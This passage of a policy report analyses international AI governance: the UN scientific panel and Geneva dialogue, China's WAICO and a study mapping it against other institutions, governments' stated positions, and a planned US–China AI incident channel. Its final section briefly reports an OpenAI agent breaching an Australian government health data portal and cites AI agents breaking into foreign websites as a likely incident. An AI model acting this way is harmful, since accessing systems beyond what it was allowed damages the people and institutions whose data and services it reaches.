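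The sixth function covers the emergencies that Ho and colleagues had left off their list. The seventh could require a regulator, but in their final report in September 2024 the advisers decided not to recommend one for now. They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, a network and a fund to build capacity in poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They had also debated an international agency, and wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

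That condition requires risks to become both more serious and more concentrated, but dangerous capabilities tend to spread to cheaper models, so risks can become more serious and less concentrated at the same time. Less concentrated risks are also harder to inspect. The advisers set no threshold and named nobody to judge whether AI had crossed it.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. It did so by consensus, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

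| Date | Step | Months since the final report |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The advisory body recommends a panel and a dialogue | 0 |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates both | 11 |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report | 21 |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Governments hold the first dialogue, in Geneva | 22 |
| May 2027 | The panel's next report and the second dialogue, in New York, are due | 32 |

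The UN panel went from recommendation to first output in less than half the time it took to found the IAEA, which needed a treaty. Kemp and colleagues had suggested a scientific panel to the UN before that recommendation, in February 2019.

### The panel's first report

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to a UN release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. This is a different method from that of the climate panel, whose experts governments nominate, and it goes some way to meet Ho and colleagues' worry about political pressure. It has not convinced everyone. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in the magazine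 *Tech Policy Press* that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. (Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.)

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. According to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, the panel found that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent. The panel also found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. It counted more than 40 governance frameworks and found them fragmented,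 inconsistent and seldom tested to see whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

The last finding supports the critics of governing by experiment, who had pointed out that nobody measures the results. But the panel wrote its report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and a fuller one is due in 2027. Its resolution also requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing policy. It can therefore report that risks have become more serious, but telling governments that it is time to create an agency would exceed its mandate.

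Supporters of a single scientific assessment argued that it would stop governments from picking the evidence they liked. There are now at least two international assessments of AI, the panel's and the older International AI Safety Report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants at a July meeting of officials and experts saw the two converge on the same risks, such as lost jobs, biosecurity and threats to individual autonomy. This is reassuring for anyone who feared contradictory findings, but Bengio chairs both the panel and the Safety Report, and the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had led the work.

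### Two days in Geneva

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the dialogue. The organizers had received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first.

The dialogue does not replace the G7, the OECD or any other forum. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a place where governments can compare and contest the approaches those forums have developed. The dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, which any state could easily support. Some participants in the Brookings meeting considered the dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

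It is uncertain how long the dialogue will last. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more dialogue, in 2027, even though more than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue. Cihon and colleagues feared that a poor central institution would be hard to get rid of, but this dialogue would end unless governments renewed it. Renewal needs only another resolution, so it avoids the long gap that spoiled Kyoto's second set of targets.

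The UN also discussed AI outside this forum. During the same week, Geneva hosted the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society that four UN bodies organized together. A new commission of about 44 politicians, agency heads and executives from companies including Nvidia and Amazon held its first meeting on 8 July. Holding the meetings in one city reduces travel, but small delegations still have to choose which ones to attend.

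### WAICO from announcement to signature

Premier Li Qiang announced WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. As China described it, the organization would admit any sovereign state, regardless of its values or political system. It would aim to widen access to AI, help countries build their own capacity, and close what Chinese officials call the global intelligence gap. China had otherwise specified only the organization's name and host city.

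On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai and commits its members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The Charter's purposes include respect for human rights, so WAICO's members have indirectly endorsed human rights, as every UN member already had.

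The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and proposed cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). This promise by China matters less for WAICO's independence than whether the organization will have its own money and who will provide it, because a single large donor could steer it without any formal privilege.

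WAICO went from announcement to signature much faster than most of the treaties in the earlier comparison. But signing is usually not the last step, and the slow part of the Kyoto Protocol came after it. WAICO is open to all countries, but its 29 founders make up only 15 percent of the UN's 193 members.

### Fifteen institutions on a map

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing. They wanted to know where WAICO would stand among the bodies that already existed. To find out, they coded fifteen institutions and texts from public documents, recording who may join, how formal the organization is and what it emphasizes. The emphasis comes from scoring each text 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles and combining five of the scores:

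orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can run from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all. For formalization, an institution earns a point for each of five things it has: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own funding, rules for voting and a settled membership. These are nine of the fifteen cases:

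| Case | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI (2025) | Club of emerging economies | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
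| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The Network | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe treaty | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would combine open membership with a focus on sovereignty and development, which no existing global organization does. The only existing initiative that combines them is China's own from 2023, which is a declaration rather than an organization. They also find that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies puts development at the center of its work, while six of the seven others do.

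The finding about development looks solid. The finding that the corner is empty is less certain, because it depends on where the corner begins. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, has the highest score for development, and scores +1.0, on the same side of zero as WAICO. It is excluded only if the corner's boundary falls between +1.0 and China's +1.5. That half-point gap is the smallest difference a coder can record on one principle, and nobody has yet checked whether a second team would assign the same scores.

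The formula also leans to one side, since it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that gave full emphasis to all five would score 3 − 2 = +1, which happens to be UNESCO's score, although such a text favors neither side. Averaging each group first would correct this:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) / 3 − (rights + safety) / 2

An evenly balanced text now scores 0. An organization that fully emphasizes sovereignty, development, openness and safety but ignores rights would score +2 on the original formula, the same as WAICO, but only +0.5 on the corrected one. It would still be on the development side of the map, but much closer to the UN.

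Guey and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with coding a plan. They coded WAICO from a founding statement but several of its competitors from negotiated legal texts. A government announcing an organization can promise everyone openness and safety before it has to compromise. They tried to limit the effect by judging each body on its statement of purpose and scoring formalization separately, and they have released their data. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which readers may want to consider, though the team treats WAICO's thin design as a finding in its own right.

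WAICO's score of 1 out of 5 is already out of date. The organization now has a founding agreement and a list of founding members, so it would probably earn at least one more point.

Guey and colleagues also expect WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that are absent from the Western-led bodies. They expect no political condition for joining and little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI. The six signatories that Xinhua names mostly fit these predictions. None was in the partnership when it began in 2020, but Russia is not a typical developing country. This is a weak test, because six of 29 signatories is a small sample and news agencies tend to mention the larger members first.

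### A rival or a caucus?

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call it competitive regime creation when states unhappy with an existing institution found a new one to challenge it. This takes more work and money than any other kind of forum shopping, because the founders have to recruit members and pay a staff instead of moving to an existing venue. Competitive regime creation requires an established institution with its own rules, a coalition dissatisfied with it, and a new institution whose rules conflict with the old ones or change them substantially.

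An international body founded as a rival to an existing one can later cooperate with it. Germany and other governments founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to wind and solar power. The two agencies later signed a partnership agreement.

WAICO meets the first two conditions if the established institutions are the Western-led clubs. It does not clearly meet the third, because it has no rules yet that could conflict with the clubs' rules. It is also hard to call WAICO a challenge to the UN, because China says the UN should have the central role and Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

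Guey and colleagues think WAICO fits best as a coordinator for the Global South, "a caucus with an address" that would gather developing countries, form a common position and take it to larger forums. But developing countries already have a caucus in the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 states that delivered a joint statement on AI in Geneva. WAICO would need to offer something the bloc can't, such as training, computing power or technical standards.

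Whether WAICO, as a second universal body, centralizes AI governance or fragments it will also depend on what it offers. AI had no umbrella institution with any authority, so WAICO is not breaking up an existing center, although two umbrella institutions are less centralized than one. If WAICO mainly trains officials, countries that now depend on scattered bilateral programs could get help in one place, which would make governance slightly more centralized for them. Their officials might also arrive at the UN better prepared.

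The danger lies in conflicting standards. WAICO might, for example, approve a model for use in hospitals and offer it cheaply to members that accepted its tests, while the Network's members, using other tests, found the same model unsafe. A country such as Indonesia would have to choose between taking the cheaper system and heeding a warning it could not check itself. In Biermann and colleagues' terms, AI governance would have moved from cooperative to conflictive fragmentation.

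So far, countries have not had to choose between American-led and Chinese-led initiatives. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. A country can easily join both as long as neither requires anything that the other forbids.

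### What governments say they want

The United States opposes any centralized governance of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and "centralised control" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The US government had let the UN resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, but a month later, on the day before the dialogue's formal launch, it made clear at the Security Council that it opposed global governance (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

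The United States still works with other countries on AI. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, and 34 nations joined the United States in a statement that favors growth in AI. Kratsios wants governance to remain local and to suit national interests, while other countries build on American technology (NewKerala, *US Rejects Global AI Control, Pushes Sovereign Tech Stack at Delhi Summit* (2026)). In each case, the United States picks the partners and the subject, which it could not do in a body where every state has an equal seat.

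China supports a central role for the UN and presents WAICO as its answer to the Global South. At the Shanghai conference, Xi also opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This was a clear reference to the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, though he did not name them. The position appeals to countries that want access to AI, and it suits China, which wants the restrictions lifted.

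In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its delegate in Geneva called the EU's approach "human-centric and grounded in international human rights law" and offered to share its experience of regulation. He wanted a shared scientific baseline, timely exchange of information about frontier AI and a panel free of outside pressure, but did not ask for a global regulator or a treaty. He said the test of the dialogue was whether participants went on working together.

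Developing states mostly asked for capacity. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to call for financing and measurable progress. The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. However, developed and developing states did not divide neatly over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statement of Japan, a G7 member, while Uruguay spoke of them much as the EU did.

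China, the EU and the United States all now claim "sovereignty", so the word does not separate the camps well either, although Guey and colleagues count it toward one pole of their map. China uses it to mean a state's right to govern AI as it sees fit. The EU's delegate promised a "sovereign AI ecosystem", by which he meant European data centers, and Kratsios offered other countries sovereign AI built on American products.

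Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! think access to AI is the subject on which the dialogue could get real commitments, since almost everyone can support it. They found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

### The US–China channel

The two leading AI powers are discussing that danger directly. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House said both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China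 AI hotline?*).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the speech. The Network works on testing, but China is not a member, so an agreement on testing methods between the two countries could matter more than another guidance document among allies.

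Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China had protested. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine-generated list. That same week in Geneva, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

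The incident channel is the most practical part of this, and much of it remains to be built. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes what it would take:

1. Each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other.
3. Technical staff on both sides, perhaps in existing safety institutes, handle the reports.
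4. Both sides protect the sensitive information they receive. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on this.

The second step is difficult because the government that knows about an incident may be embarrassed by it or may want to study it before a rival does. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, doubts that the two countries can cooperate much beyond this, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

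An emergency contact point was one of the functions with the best case for a single international provider, but the United States and China have begun setting one up by themselves. They can move quickly, and they host most of the companies whose systems might cause an incident. But VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal of the Australian government. Australia can help test such agents as a member of the Network, but it is not part of the channel between the United States and China. The September agreement would not require anyone to notify the Australian government if a Chinese agent caused a similar breach.
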